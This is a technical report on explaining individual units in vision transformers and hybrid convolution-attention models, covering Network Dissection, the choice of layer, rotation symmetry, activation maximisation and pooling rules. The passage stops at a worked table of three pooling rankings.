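# Explaining individual units in vision transformers and hybrid convolution-attention models

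## What a unit is in a convolutional network, and what a vision transformer changes

An image classifier turns pixels into class scores through a series of layers, each of which produces thousands of intermediate numbers. Per-unit explanation picks out one small component of a layer, the *unit*, and describes which images, or parts of images, make its value high. Researchers developed most of the methods on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), where the natural unit is a channel, whose values form a map of the image. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and hybrid models combine the two designs. In both, there are several candidates for the unit, and some steps of the older methods are less well justified.

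*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number. A channel qualifies once some rule reduces its map to one number. A weighted combination of channels also qualifies, as does a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few active components). According to the paper, an explanation should be a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so it must be right about images that give low values as well as those that give high ones.

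Such explanations add to what the better-known saliency maps show, which is where in a picture the evidence for a decision lies. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines what the network detects there and whether the detection matters. Bau and colleagues studied VGG-16, a CNN, after training it to classify 365 kinds of scene. No training label named an airplane, yet one channel responded to airplanes, and a threshold on its peak value separated airplane photographs from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. When they set four of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Those four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing twenty channels lowered this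 accuracy to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They had chosen the channels for their effect on the ski resort class, but they ranked them on training images and measured the drop on held-out ones.

### A channel and its activation map

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, often three positions high and three wide, and as deep as the number of input channels. The layer slides the filter across its input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinearity, typically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One filter's results at all positions form a grid called the *activation map*, which is one channel of the layer's output. At a single position, the layer's output is a vector with one entry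 per channel.

Many papers call a channel a "neuron", and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) states this convention in a footnote. The convention is harmless in a CNN, where the same weights produce every entry of a channel's map. For transformers, the word has been used in more than one sense, so readers should check which numbers it covers in each paper.

### The common pipeline

Per-unit methods differ mainly in how they produce the description. Around that step most of them share a procedure:

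1. Choose a *probing set*, the images on which to record the unit.
2. Run every image through the network and store the unit's activations. For a channel, this gives one map per image.
3. Reduce each map to one number. Oikarinen and Weng take the mean over positions and note that any function returning a single number would do; the choice of this pooling rule matters more in a transformer.
4. Sort the images by that number and keep the highest as *exemplars*.
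5. Attach a description, either from a fixed list of concepts or as free text.
6. Test the description.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng write the last step, evaluation, as a score $s(a_k, c_t)$. The vector $a_k$ holds the unit's activations on the probing set, with one entry per image, pixel or token, and $c_t$ is a vector of the same length that records the presence of the concept $t$. They fit evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme, including methods as different as crowd workers' votes on exemplars and the overlap of pixel masks. They add that the test should not use the images that produced the description, or overfitting will raise the score.

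The description step has changed most. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Network Dissection matched units to labelled concepts, MILAN trained a small generative network to describe a unit's exemplars, Describe-and-Dissect used pre-trained language models instead, and MAIA gave a language-model agent tools for generating and editing test images. The rest of the procedure is still in use. *LINE* (2026) compares descriptions of units in ResNet50, a CNN, and in DINOv3, a recent vision model, by showing for each unit the four ImageNet images that activate it most, the competing descriptions, and a score for each description.

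### Network Dissection, the model case

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as a crude segmentation model and asked which concept it segments best. Because this needs images with labelled pixels, they assembled a probing set, Broden, from five existing datasets plus automatically assigned colour names. Its 1,197 concepts are objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

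For a channel $k$ and a concept $c$ the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Collect the activation map $A_k(x)$ for every image $x$.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each channel gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between grid points. Each grid point sits at the centre of its receptive field, the patch of image that can affect it.
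4. Mark as active every pixel at or above the threshold. This gives a binary mask $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare it with the concept's mask $L_c(x)$ by intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The sums run only over images that carry at least one label of the concept's category, because not every source dataset labelled everything.

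A toy case with three images, all of which have object labels, shows the arithmetic. The numbers are pixel counts.

| Image | Active pixels | "Dog" pixels | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The IoU is 4/16, or 0.25. Summing before dividing matters, because averaging the three images' separate scores would give 0.13. The false alarm in image 2 and the missed dog in image 3 both enlarge the union, which lowers the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the same property with whole images. In their example, a unit is active on the first three of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" scores 1. "Dog" (0.67) and "cat" (0.33) score lower because they are too narrow, and "animal" (0.5) scores lower because it is too broad.

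A cutoff of 0.04 is somewhat lenient, but less so than it looks, because step 2 fixes the active area in advance. If the active mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels and a concept covers 5%, a mask lying entirely inside the concept still reaches only 0.005/0.05 = 0.10. Even a clean unit therefore can't score high on a common concept. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show a train detector in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.293 and one in VGG-16 with 0.058. The cutoff is a convention, and moving it changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

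To test the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted image regions for each unit of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They compared only units that people had already found interpretable. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by humans. Some of the mismatch comes from Broden's limited vocabulary, because a unit that responds to something absent from Broden will score badly or get the nearest available label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the example of a unit labelled "crosswalk" that human annotators described as "horizontal lines".

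The 2020 study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues raised the share of activations counted as active to the top 1%, replaced human pixel labels with the output of a segmentation model covering 1,825 concepts, and switched to scoring units on held-out images. Its IoU scores are therefore not comparable with those from the earlier version.

One experiment in the original paper bears directly on transformers. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions of a layer's activation space, a single channel would be no better a unit than a random mixture of channels. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new channel mixed all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, since it can be reversed exactly, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concepts with a matching unit. In that network, at least, individual channels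 were better units than random mixtures of them.

### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The standard example here is the paper's ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16 × 16-pixel patches, applied to a 224 × 224-pixel image.

The model cuts the image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a *patch token*. The model puts one more learned vector in front, the *class token* (CLS), which belongs to no patch, and adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens. The result is a table $z_0$ with 197 rows and 768 columns. Twelve blocks with the same structure then update the table. After the last block, the classification head uses only the CLS row as input.

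With $z$ for the table entering a block, the block computes

$$u = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z))$$

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(u)\,W_1 + b_1)$$

$$z_{\text{new}} = u + h\,W_2 + b_2$$

Layer normalisation (LN) gives every token's vector the same mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel.

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. Each of the 12 heads computes from every token three vectors of 64 numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weights

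$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{64}\right)$$

form a 197 × 197 table. Row $i$ holds the shares in which token $i$ receives the values of all the tokens, and the head's output is $Av$. A final matrix mixes the 12 outputs and returns them to width 768.

The second and third lines are the MLP, a two-layer network that processes each token separately with the same weights. $W_1$ widens the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, the GELU (a smooth variant of the ReLU) transforms each number separately, and $W_2$ reduces the vector back to 768. The 3,072 values after the GELU are the *hidden MLP units*, and the 12 blocks contain 36,864 of them in total. The attention layer and the MLP each add their output to a running table of token vectors called the *residual stream*.

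| Quantity in one block of ViT-B/16 | Size for one image |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 197 tokens × 768 channels |
| Query, key or value, per head | 197 tokens × 64 channels |
| Attention weights, per head | 197 × 197 |
| Hidden MLP activations | 197 tokens × 3,072 channels |

Authors differ on which of these numbers make up "a neuron". Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, stack one channel's values over all patches into a single neuron, which corresponds most closely to a convolutional channel with its map. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, use the word for one channel at one patch. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) does the same, and notes that a vision transformer has no canonical neuron axis. Under this definition, a 768-channel layer has up to 151,296 candidate neurons, of which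 the paper kept 2,000. Two papers can therefore report results on the "neurons" of the same layer while using definitions that give counts almost 200 times apart.

### Three convolutional assumptions

The pipeline runs on a transformer without an error message, but whether its output means the same thing depends on three properties that a convolutional layer has by construction.

**The ReLU acts on each channel separately.** Mixing the channels before it would change what the network computes, so the architecture itself singles out the channels as axes. This is consistent with the rotation result on AlexNet. The hidden MLP units in a transformer block have the same property, because the GELU acts on each one separately. The residual stream does not have it. With layer normalisation suitably rewritten, one could rotate everything the model writes to the stream and reverse the rotation wherever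 a layer reads from it, without changing the model's outputs. The rewriting is needed because layer normalisation subtracts the mean over the channels and gives each channel its own scale and offset. One can move the subtraction into the weights and embeddings that write to the stream, and the scales and offsets into the weights that read from it. The remaining step only divides each token's vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation does not change. The design therefore does not tie a concept to a single residual channel, though training may still do so.

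Queries, keys and values also lack a nonlinearity, and there is some evidence that this matters. Ghiasi and colleagues generated images to maximise the activation of single channels. They got recognisable patterns from the hidden MLP units but mostly high-frequency noise from queries, keys and values. They attribute the noise to many concepts having to share a small number of dimensions. The missing nonlinearity could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Both are reasons to choose carefully which layer to interpret.

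A convolutional map stays aligned with the image because each value depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. Network Dissection relies on this when it enlarges the map and lays it over the image. For a 224 × 224 image, a ViT-B/16 channel also gives a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the map from VGG-16's last convolutional layer. But attention can move information between any two patches as early as the first block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP layers are local. The model has to learn almost everything else about the two-dimensional layout.

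Vision transformers often do learn to keep each token matched to its own image patch. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found a mixture of short-range and long-range attention heads in the lowest layers. They also compared each token in the final block with the input patches, using a statistical measure of similarity between sets of activations. Most tokens were closest to their own patch, while positions in a ResNet, the CNN used for comparison, were much less distinct. Ghiasi and colleagues saw the same alignment in the maps of single channels, but only up to the last block, where the maps became nearly uniform. They also applied the classification head, trained on CLS, to each patch token. It still classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average over patches, compared with 84.20% for the normal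 model.

Ghiasi and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier paper, which seems too strong. A token can encode the class of the whole image and still resemble its own patch more than any other. When drawing maps, it is safer to treat alignment in a transformer as a result of training and check it for each model and layer. One reason is that when Raghu and colleagues trained the larger models on ImageNet alone, without first training on a bigger dataset, the low layers did not learn to attend locally.

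Every value in a convolutional map comes from applying the same filter to the same sort of input, so it makes sense to pool all positions when setting a threshold. A transformer channel has 196 values from patch tokens and one from the CLS token, and the CLS value behaves differently. At each layer, Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the vector a token carries forward with the size of the update the layer adds. In the first half of the network, the CLS vector changed relatively little while the patch tokens received large updates, and in the second half the pattern reversed.

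The CLS token could make a method like Network Dissection fail completely, because the method counts only a channel's top 0.5% of values as active, and one token in 197 is 0.51% of all positions. If a channel were higher at CLS than at any patch, the CLS values alone would fill the top 0.5%, and no pixel of any image would count as active. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) avoids the problem by dropping CLS and treating the patch tokens as an approximate spatial grid.

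Leaving CLS out of the analysis causes a different problem when measuring effects on the output, because the head uses CLS. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) encountered this problem with a method that splits a layer's activations into named concepts. On the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, the method reconstructed the representation with an accuracy score of 0.98, but deleting the concepts, which should have hurt classification, scored 0.02. The CLS token had kept its value from the original run, so the deletion hardly affected the output. The near-zero score is therefore a result of the test setup and not evidence that the concepts are unimportant, although the paper also reports that their maps were only weakly localised.

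### Hybrid models

A *hybrid model* combines convolutional layers with attention layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the term for an arrangement in which a CNN processes the image first and the transformer takes the positions of the CNN's output as its tokens, instead of raw patches. Later designs interleave the two kinds of layer in other ways, and this report uses the term for all of them. In the original arrangement, the unit changes where the CNN's output enters the transformer. Before that point, a unit is a channel with a map that the convolution keeps aligned with the image. After it, each token starts from a vector that already summarises a region larger than its own grid cell, and attention then mixes the tokens as in any other transformer.

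## Choosing which layer's units to read

A vision transformer block has several places to record activations, and the case for treating a single channel as a meaningful unit is much stronger at some of them than at others. The table lists the candidate places in ViT-B/16, where every channel has a value at each of the 197 tokens.

| Site | Per block | In 12 blocks | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
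| Hidden MLP units, after the GELU | 3,072 | 36,864 | from about −0.17 upwards |
| MLP output, before it joins the stream | 768 | 9,216 | either sign |
| Residual stream, at the end of the block | 768 | 9,216 | either sign |
| Queries | 768 (12 heads × 64) | 9,216 | either sign |
| Keys | 768 (12 × 64) | 9,216 | either sign |
| Values | 768 (12 × 64) | 9,216 | either sign |
| Whole attention heads | 12 | 144 | not a single number |

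One can also record the residual stream right after the patch embedding and between each attention layer and its MLP, which gives 25 reading points in total for the same 768 channels. A head produces a table of attention weights and a vector of 64 numbers per token. To treat a head as a unit with a single value, one has to choose a summary, such as the weight that the CLS token gives to one patch.

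Variable names in code are easy to misread. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, index an array called `hidden_states`, which holds the residual stream, not the hidden MLP layer. Checking the width can help because an array of width 3,072 in this model must come from the hidden MLP layer, but the width does not show whether it was recorded before or after the GELU.

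### Why the axes matter

Suppose a residual stream had only two channels, the first for dogs and the second for grass. A picture of a dog gives the vector (5, 0) and a picture of a lawn gives (0, 5). A later layer detects dogs by reading the stream with the weights (1, 0). Now rotate the stream with the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dog picture becomes (3, 4) and the lawn becomes (−4, 3). If the reading weights rotate in the same way, to (0.6, 0.8), the layer still computes 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5 for the dog and 0.6 · (−4) + 0.8 · 3 = 0 for the lawn. This works for any stream vector $x$ and any reading weights $w$, because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity:

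$$(Rw)^{\top}(Rx) = w^{\top}R^{\top}R\,x = w^{\top}x$$

Layers that write to the stream need their outputs rotated as well. The model then behaves exactly as before, but a per-unit analysis gives different results. The first channel, which used to respond to dogs and ignore lawns, is now high for dogs and strongly negative for lawns, and the second channel responds to both. The model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one version over the other.

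Applying a GELU to each channel removes this freedom, although renumbering the channels is still harmless. In the original axes, the lawn's (0, 5) passes through almost unchanged. In the rotated axes, the GELU turns (−4, 3) into roughly (0, 3), and rotating the result back gives (2.4, 1.8). The lawn's dog value has risen from 0 to 2.4, and its grass value has fallen from 5 to 1.8. Adjusting the next layer's weights cannot repair this for all images, because the GELU maps every strongly negative value to nearly 0.

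*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for cases where a layer's architecture makes features more likely to line up with the axes, and it reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. Even then, hidden units often respond to several unrelated things.

Queries, keys and values allow even more mixing than the stream. A head uses its queries and keys only through their products. One can therefore multiply the query weights $W_Q$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, and the key weights $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse, without changing a single attention weight:

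$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

The same trick works for the values and the output matrix that follows them. Because $M$ can stretch and shear as well as rotate, there is very little reason to expect a single query channel to have a meaning of its own. $M$ can mix channels only within a head, however, because the softmax treats each head's scores separately. A whole head is therefore better defined than any of its 64 channels.

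*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) avoids the problem with reading queries and keys by applying a singular value decomposition to the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. This gives pairs of directions that do not depend on $M$, with a strength for each pair. A token whose vector lies along the first direction of a pair attends more to tokens along the second. In a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, a model trained without labels, most of the interaction strength came from the tokens' content, meaning what remains of a token's vector after subtracting the average for its position. The heads also specialised, with some mainly matching content with content, and others content with position or position with position.

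### Residual-stream channels in trained models

The two-channel example leaves out layer normalisation, which would reduce every two-channel vector to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before applying its learned scales and offsets. In the full model, the rotation depends on rewriting layer normalisation as described in the previous section.

That rewriting proves that a rotated model with the same outputs exists, but not that training is equally likely to arrive at either version. Training adjusts a separate scale for each channel, and the usual optimiser, Adam, also treats each weight separately, dividing its update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suggested in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that choices of optimiser might explain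 why a few stream channels have extreme values.

These *outlier channels* are the most visible departure from rotational symmetry, and most of the evidence about them comes from language models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the outliers almost disappeared with a modified Adam that computes its running averages in a rotated basis. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which kurtosis, a measure of how far extreme values dominate a distribution, rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower with plain stochastic gradient descent. But Adam alone does not produce outliers in every architecture. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations in Adam-trained models whose architecture was changed to replace the rescaling that the outliers had provided.

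If an outlier channel is large on every image, its value on the exemplars differs from its value on other images by only a small fraction, and an analyst can waste a lot of time describing what may be noise. *From Attention to Activation* hypothesizes that such channels correspond to no meaningful feature of the input. Vision transformers have related problems. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), some massive activations act as constant biases for attention, and tokens with unusually large vectors appear on uninformative patches. Plotting each channel's mean and spread over the probing set will expose most of these cases before anyone tries to describe them.

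In convolutional networks, the ordinary channels seem to be better units than random mixtures of channels. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found axes that recurred across architectures and training objectives and also matched axes in brain recordings.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They recorded the models' hidden states on 627 sentences. Using some of the sentences, they matched each channel of one model to the most correlated channel of another, then measured the correlation between matched channels on the rest. They repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's activations. The rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs of models, from 0.27 to 0.25 on average.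 Across all their comparisons, which also included brain responses and linguistic features, the original channels generally did worse than the best rotation that optimisation could find.

The effect is consistent enough to be hard to dismiss, but it is small. Most of the similarity between channels of two models remains when a random mixture of channels replaces one of them. By contrast, rotating AlexNet's fifth layer, which has a ReLU, removed 80% of the distinct concepts. The two measures are on different scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the contrast is what we would expect from the argument about nonlinearities.

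Neither study settles whether the channels in a vision transformer's residual stream can be described better than random directions. Anyone who wants to describe these channels can run the control on their own model by randomly rotating the layer's activations, describing the rotated channels with the same method, and comparing the scores. If the rotated channels score as well, the original ones have no special status.

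Residual channels have some continuity from block to block, because the skip connections carry each value forward and the layers only add to it. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that visualisations of the same channel in different layers can look alike for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this continuity much more. From the second layer on, they build the picture for channel $j$ by taking an attention-weighted average of the pictures for channel $j$ one layer below. This ignores the MLP, as well as the value and output matrices, which mix all the channels. The result shows which patches attention could have drawn on, but it is weak evidence about what channel $j$ represents deep in the network.

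### Activation maximisation

The best-known comparison between sites, by Ghiasi and colleagues, used activation maximisation. This method constructs an image that excites the unit, rather than searching a probing set for exemplars. Zhu and Cangelosi trace it to 2009 work by Erhan and colleagues.

1. Choose a layer $l$ and a channel $i$. The objective is the sum of the channel's values $f_{l,i,p}$ over all patches $p$.
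2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Make eight altered copies. Shift each by up to 32 pixels in either direction, rescale and offset its colours at random, and add Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 at the beginning of the run to 0 at the end.
4. Run the copies through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and add up their objectives.
5. Subtract a penalty on total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.
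6. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels of the unaltered image, and change them slightly in the direction that raises the result.
7. Repeat from step 3, for 400 steps in total, with a learning rate that falls from 0.1 to 0.

With $a_k(x)$ for the $k$-th altered copy of image $x$, the search is for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_k \Big[\sum_p f_{l,i,p}(a_k(x)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(a_k(x))\Big]$$

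where $\lambda = 0.00005$. Ghiasi and colleagues print a plus sign before the penalty, but they describe it as a penalty, and in a maximisation that requires a minus.

Steps 3 and 5 are the regularisers. Without them, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that excites the unit but that people can't interpret. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) links this noise to networks' sensitivity to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that alter the output. Random shifts, colour changes and noise favour patterns that survive small alterations, and the penalty favours smooth areas. However, smoothing also suppresses genuine fine detail such as edges. Readability therefore depends partly on the regulariser, which may be partly at fault when an image is unreadable.

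For the hidden MLP units, the images progressed from edges and textures in early blocks to whole objects in late ones. One unit in the fifth block produced an image that resembled gravel. The ImageNet photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit's activation map was high on the pebbles and low on the lizard. Pairing synthetic images with real photographs in this way is good practice because it provides a check on the synthetic images. Queries, keys and values instead gave high-frequency noise in both early and deep blocks. The inputs to the attention layers, also 768 wide, gave roughly meaningful images in early blocks but not in deeper ones. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models, including ViT-B/16.

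Their explanation is that many concepts have to share too few dimensions. If early layers have fewer features to represent, this would also explain why early attention inputs give better images. The hidden layer is four times as wide, so it has more room to keep features apart.

One could separate the effect of width from that of the missing nonlinearity by randomly rotating the 3,072 hidden activations and optimising images for the rotated channels. The width would stay the same, so if the images turned to noise, the change of axes would be the cause. The AlexNet rotation experiment had this design. Its result makes the axes a likely part of the explanation in transformers too, but it can't show how much width adds. The transformer comparison consists of example images, without readability scores.

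Later work has done more to improve the optimisation than to test which site to read. Zhu and Cangelosi optimised images for residual-stream channels in the first five layers of ViT-B/16, using 1,000 steps and representing the image by its Fourier coefficients to limit noise. They saw dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers, and more complex patterns that spread over the whole image by the fifth. They judged the images by eye and found them harder to interpret than those from CNNs. The result agrees with the earlier finding that shallow sites of width 768 produce visible patterns, but the study doesn't show which site is better because it didn't include hidden MLP units for comparison. Some of the regular patterns may reflect the patch grid.

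Another recurring fault is repetition, which the objective encourages because tiling one pattern across the image increases the sum over patches. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore replaces maximisation with matching, adjusting the image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference images. For an inner unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most. On ViT-L/32, VITAL produced recognisable objects where older methods produced repetitive patterns, but these images were for output classes, so they don't help in choosing between sites. An image built to resemble a unit's top-activating patches also can't serve as independent evidence about the unit.

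The ranking of sites therefore still depends on the examples from 2022. Following this ranking is reasonable, mainly because the argument about axes supports the same ranking. Optimised images are best used to supplement real exemplars. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that natural exemplars may be more informative even for CNNs.

### Activations with two signs

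Most per-unit methods sort images by activation and describe the top. After a ReLU this is natural, since the lowest possible value is zero. The GELU is slightly different. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) gives its exact form as

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. The function reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$ and then rises back towards zero, so that $z = -3$ gives only −0.004. The lowest values after the GELU thus come from mildly negative inputs. Images that are strongly opposed to the unit's weights end up near zero, next to those that hardly affect it. To find them one has to record before the GELU.

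In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, the classifiers use neuron values after the GELU because the next weight matrix acts on those values linearly. The histograms often show the values before the GELU, where the negative range is visible.

The small negative values can also distort the ranking of images by mean activation. In an extreme case, a unit has the value 4 on six patches and −0.17 on the other 190. Its mean over the image is −0.04, so the image ranks below one on which the unit is zero everywhere.

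Negative values also affect the output of language models. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), setting only the negative inputs of selected units to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests and had less effect on other tasks. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) traces one unit's behaviour to negative values of Swish, a function similar to the GELU. That unit belongs to a gated MLP, which multiplies the Swish output by a second linear projection of the input, so the finding may not apply to the plain MLP of ViT-B/16.

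In the residual stream the problem is more serious. Like a rotation, flipping the sign of one channel, along with every weight that reads or writes it, doesn't change what the model computes. Which end of the channel counts as "highest" is therefore arbitrary, and a method that keeps only the top exemplars describes only that half. In the dog-and-lawn example, the rotated channel had the values 3 for dogs and −4 for lawns. Its top exemplars would lead to the label "dog", although its response to lawns is larger in magnitude.

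The remedy is to collect the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, and to describe each set separately. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* applies the same idea to neurons in visual area V4. Many of them responded in a graded way between the two extremes.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, object to ranking by activation altogether. They criticise what they call the activation-magnitude assumption, that a larger activation means the unit's concept is more strongly present in the model's processing. They argue that a unit can have a high activation even when its concept plays no part in the prediction, and that a negative activation can support a prediction. Their method instead uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. They train a linear map from a layer's activations into that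 space, so that an image's activations land near both the image and the label predicted by the model being explained. They then describe a single channel by its position in the space.

Their own tests only partly support the criticism. For each ImageNet class, they selected five residual-stream channels in the tenth layer of ViT-B/16 and set them to zero or doubled them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for their selection and for a simple selection by activation value.

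| Model | Selection | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | by activation value | −8.98 | +2.27 |
| ResNet-50 | MICLIP | −17.24 | +5.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | by activation value | −1.43 | −0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | MICLIP | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | by activation value | −23.30 | −8.05 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | MICLIP | −1.50 | +1.10 |

In the CNN, Shi and colleagues clearly found more relevant channels than the simple ranking did. In both transformers, removing the channels with high activations lowered accuracy more than removing theirs. This doesn't show that the ranking works better, because doubling the same channels also lowered accuracy, which is not expected of channels that represent the correct class. Outlier channels on which all classes depend would produce this pattern, though the experiment does not test that explanation. In the supervised ViT-B/16, the effects of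 single channels were all small, but removing five sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions rather than channels, lowered accuracy by up to 32 points.

### What each site is suited to

Hidden MLP units, read after the GELU, are the best starting point for finding which visual patterns a model detects. Their axes and sign are fixed by the computation, and the maps and exemplars used for CNNs apply to them with the fewest changes. Their effects are also convenient to trace, because the MLP multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's own row of 768 weights in $W_2$ and adds the result to the stream.

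The MLP output is the sum of 3,072 such contributions and a constant. Its individual coordinates are as weak a choice of unit to read as those of the residual stream, but the whole vector is useful for measuring how much a block changes a token and in which direction.

The residual stream is the place to study what information is available at a given depth, since every later layer reads from it. Looking for directions there is better than describing the 768 channels one at a time. Karayalçin et al. (2026) take this view in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, and note that one can derive a feature's direction by contrasting sets of examples. A single channel is worth describing if it is an outlier or has outperformed randomly rotated channels in the control.

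Explaining why one token attends to another requires reading the queries and keys together within each head. The values and the output matrix determine what a head passes on. Whole heads are useful for studying how information moves between patches or into the CLS token, but with only 144 in the model, they are usually too coarse to represent single visual concepts.

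## Channel or token: deciding what counts as one unit

After choosing a layer, an analyst still has to decide which of its numbers belong together. The hidden MLP layer of a single block in ViT-B/16 produces 197 × 3,072 values for each image, but ranking images by a unit requires one value per image. Let

$$A[i, t, c]$$

be the activation for image $i$, token $t$ and channel $c$. Token 0 is CLS, and tokens 1 to $N$ are the patch tokens, with $N = 196$ in this model.

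A *channel-level unit* is one channel taken over all tokens, the closest match to a convolutional channel. A pooling rule then turns these values into one number per image, most often the mean or the maximum over the patch tokens:

$$\mathrm{mean}_c(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A[i,t,c] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{max}_c(i) = \max_{1 \le t \le N} A[i,t,c]$$

A *token-level unit* is read at a single token. It can be one channel's value, $A[i,t,c]$, or the token's whole vector across all channels, $A[i,t,:]$. Ranking images by the whole vector requires first reducing it to a score, for example with a projection.

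Reading a channel only at the CLS token, $A[i,0,c]$, uses a single token, but it also works as a pooling rule because every image has exactly one CLS token.

| Reading | Question it answers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, mean over patches | How strongly does the channel respond across the whole image? | Small objects |
| Channel, maximum over patches | Does the channel respond strongly anywhere? | How much of the image shows the pattern |
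| Channel at CLS | What does the channel register in the model's summary of the image? | Where the evidence is |
| One channel at one patch | How does the channel respond at this position? | The same pattern anywhere else |
| A token's whole vector | What does the model represent at this position? | Which channels matter, and what they respond to |

### One channel, three rankings

Suppose a model has only four patches, and one of its channels gives these values on three images.

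| Image | CLS | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| C | **2.0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

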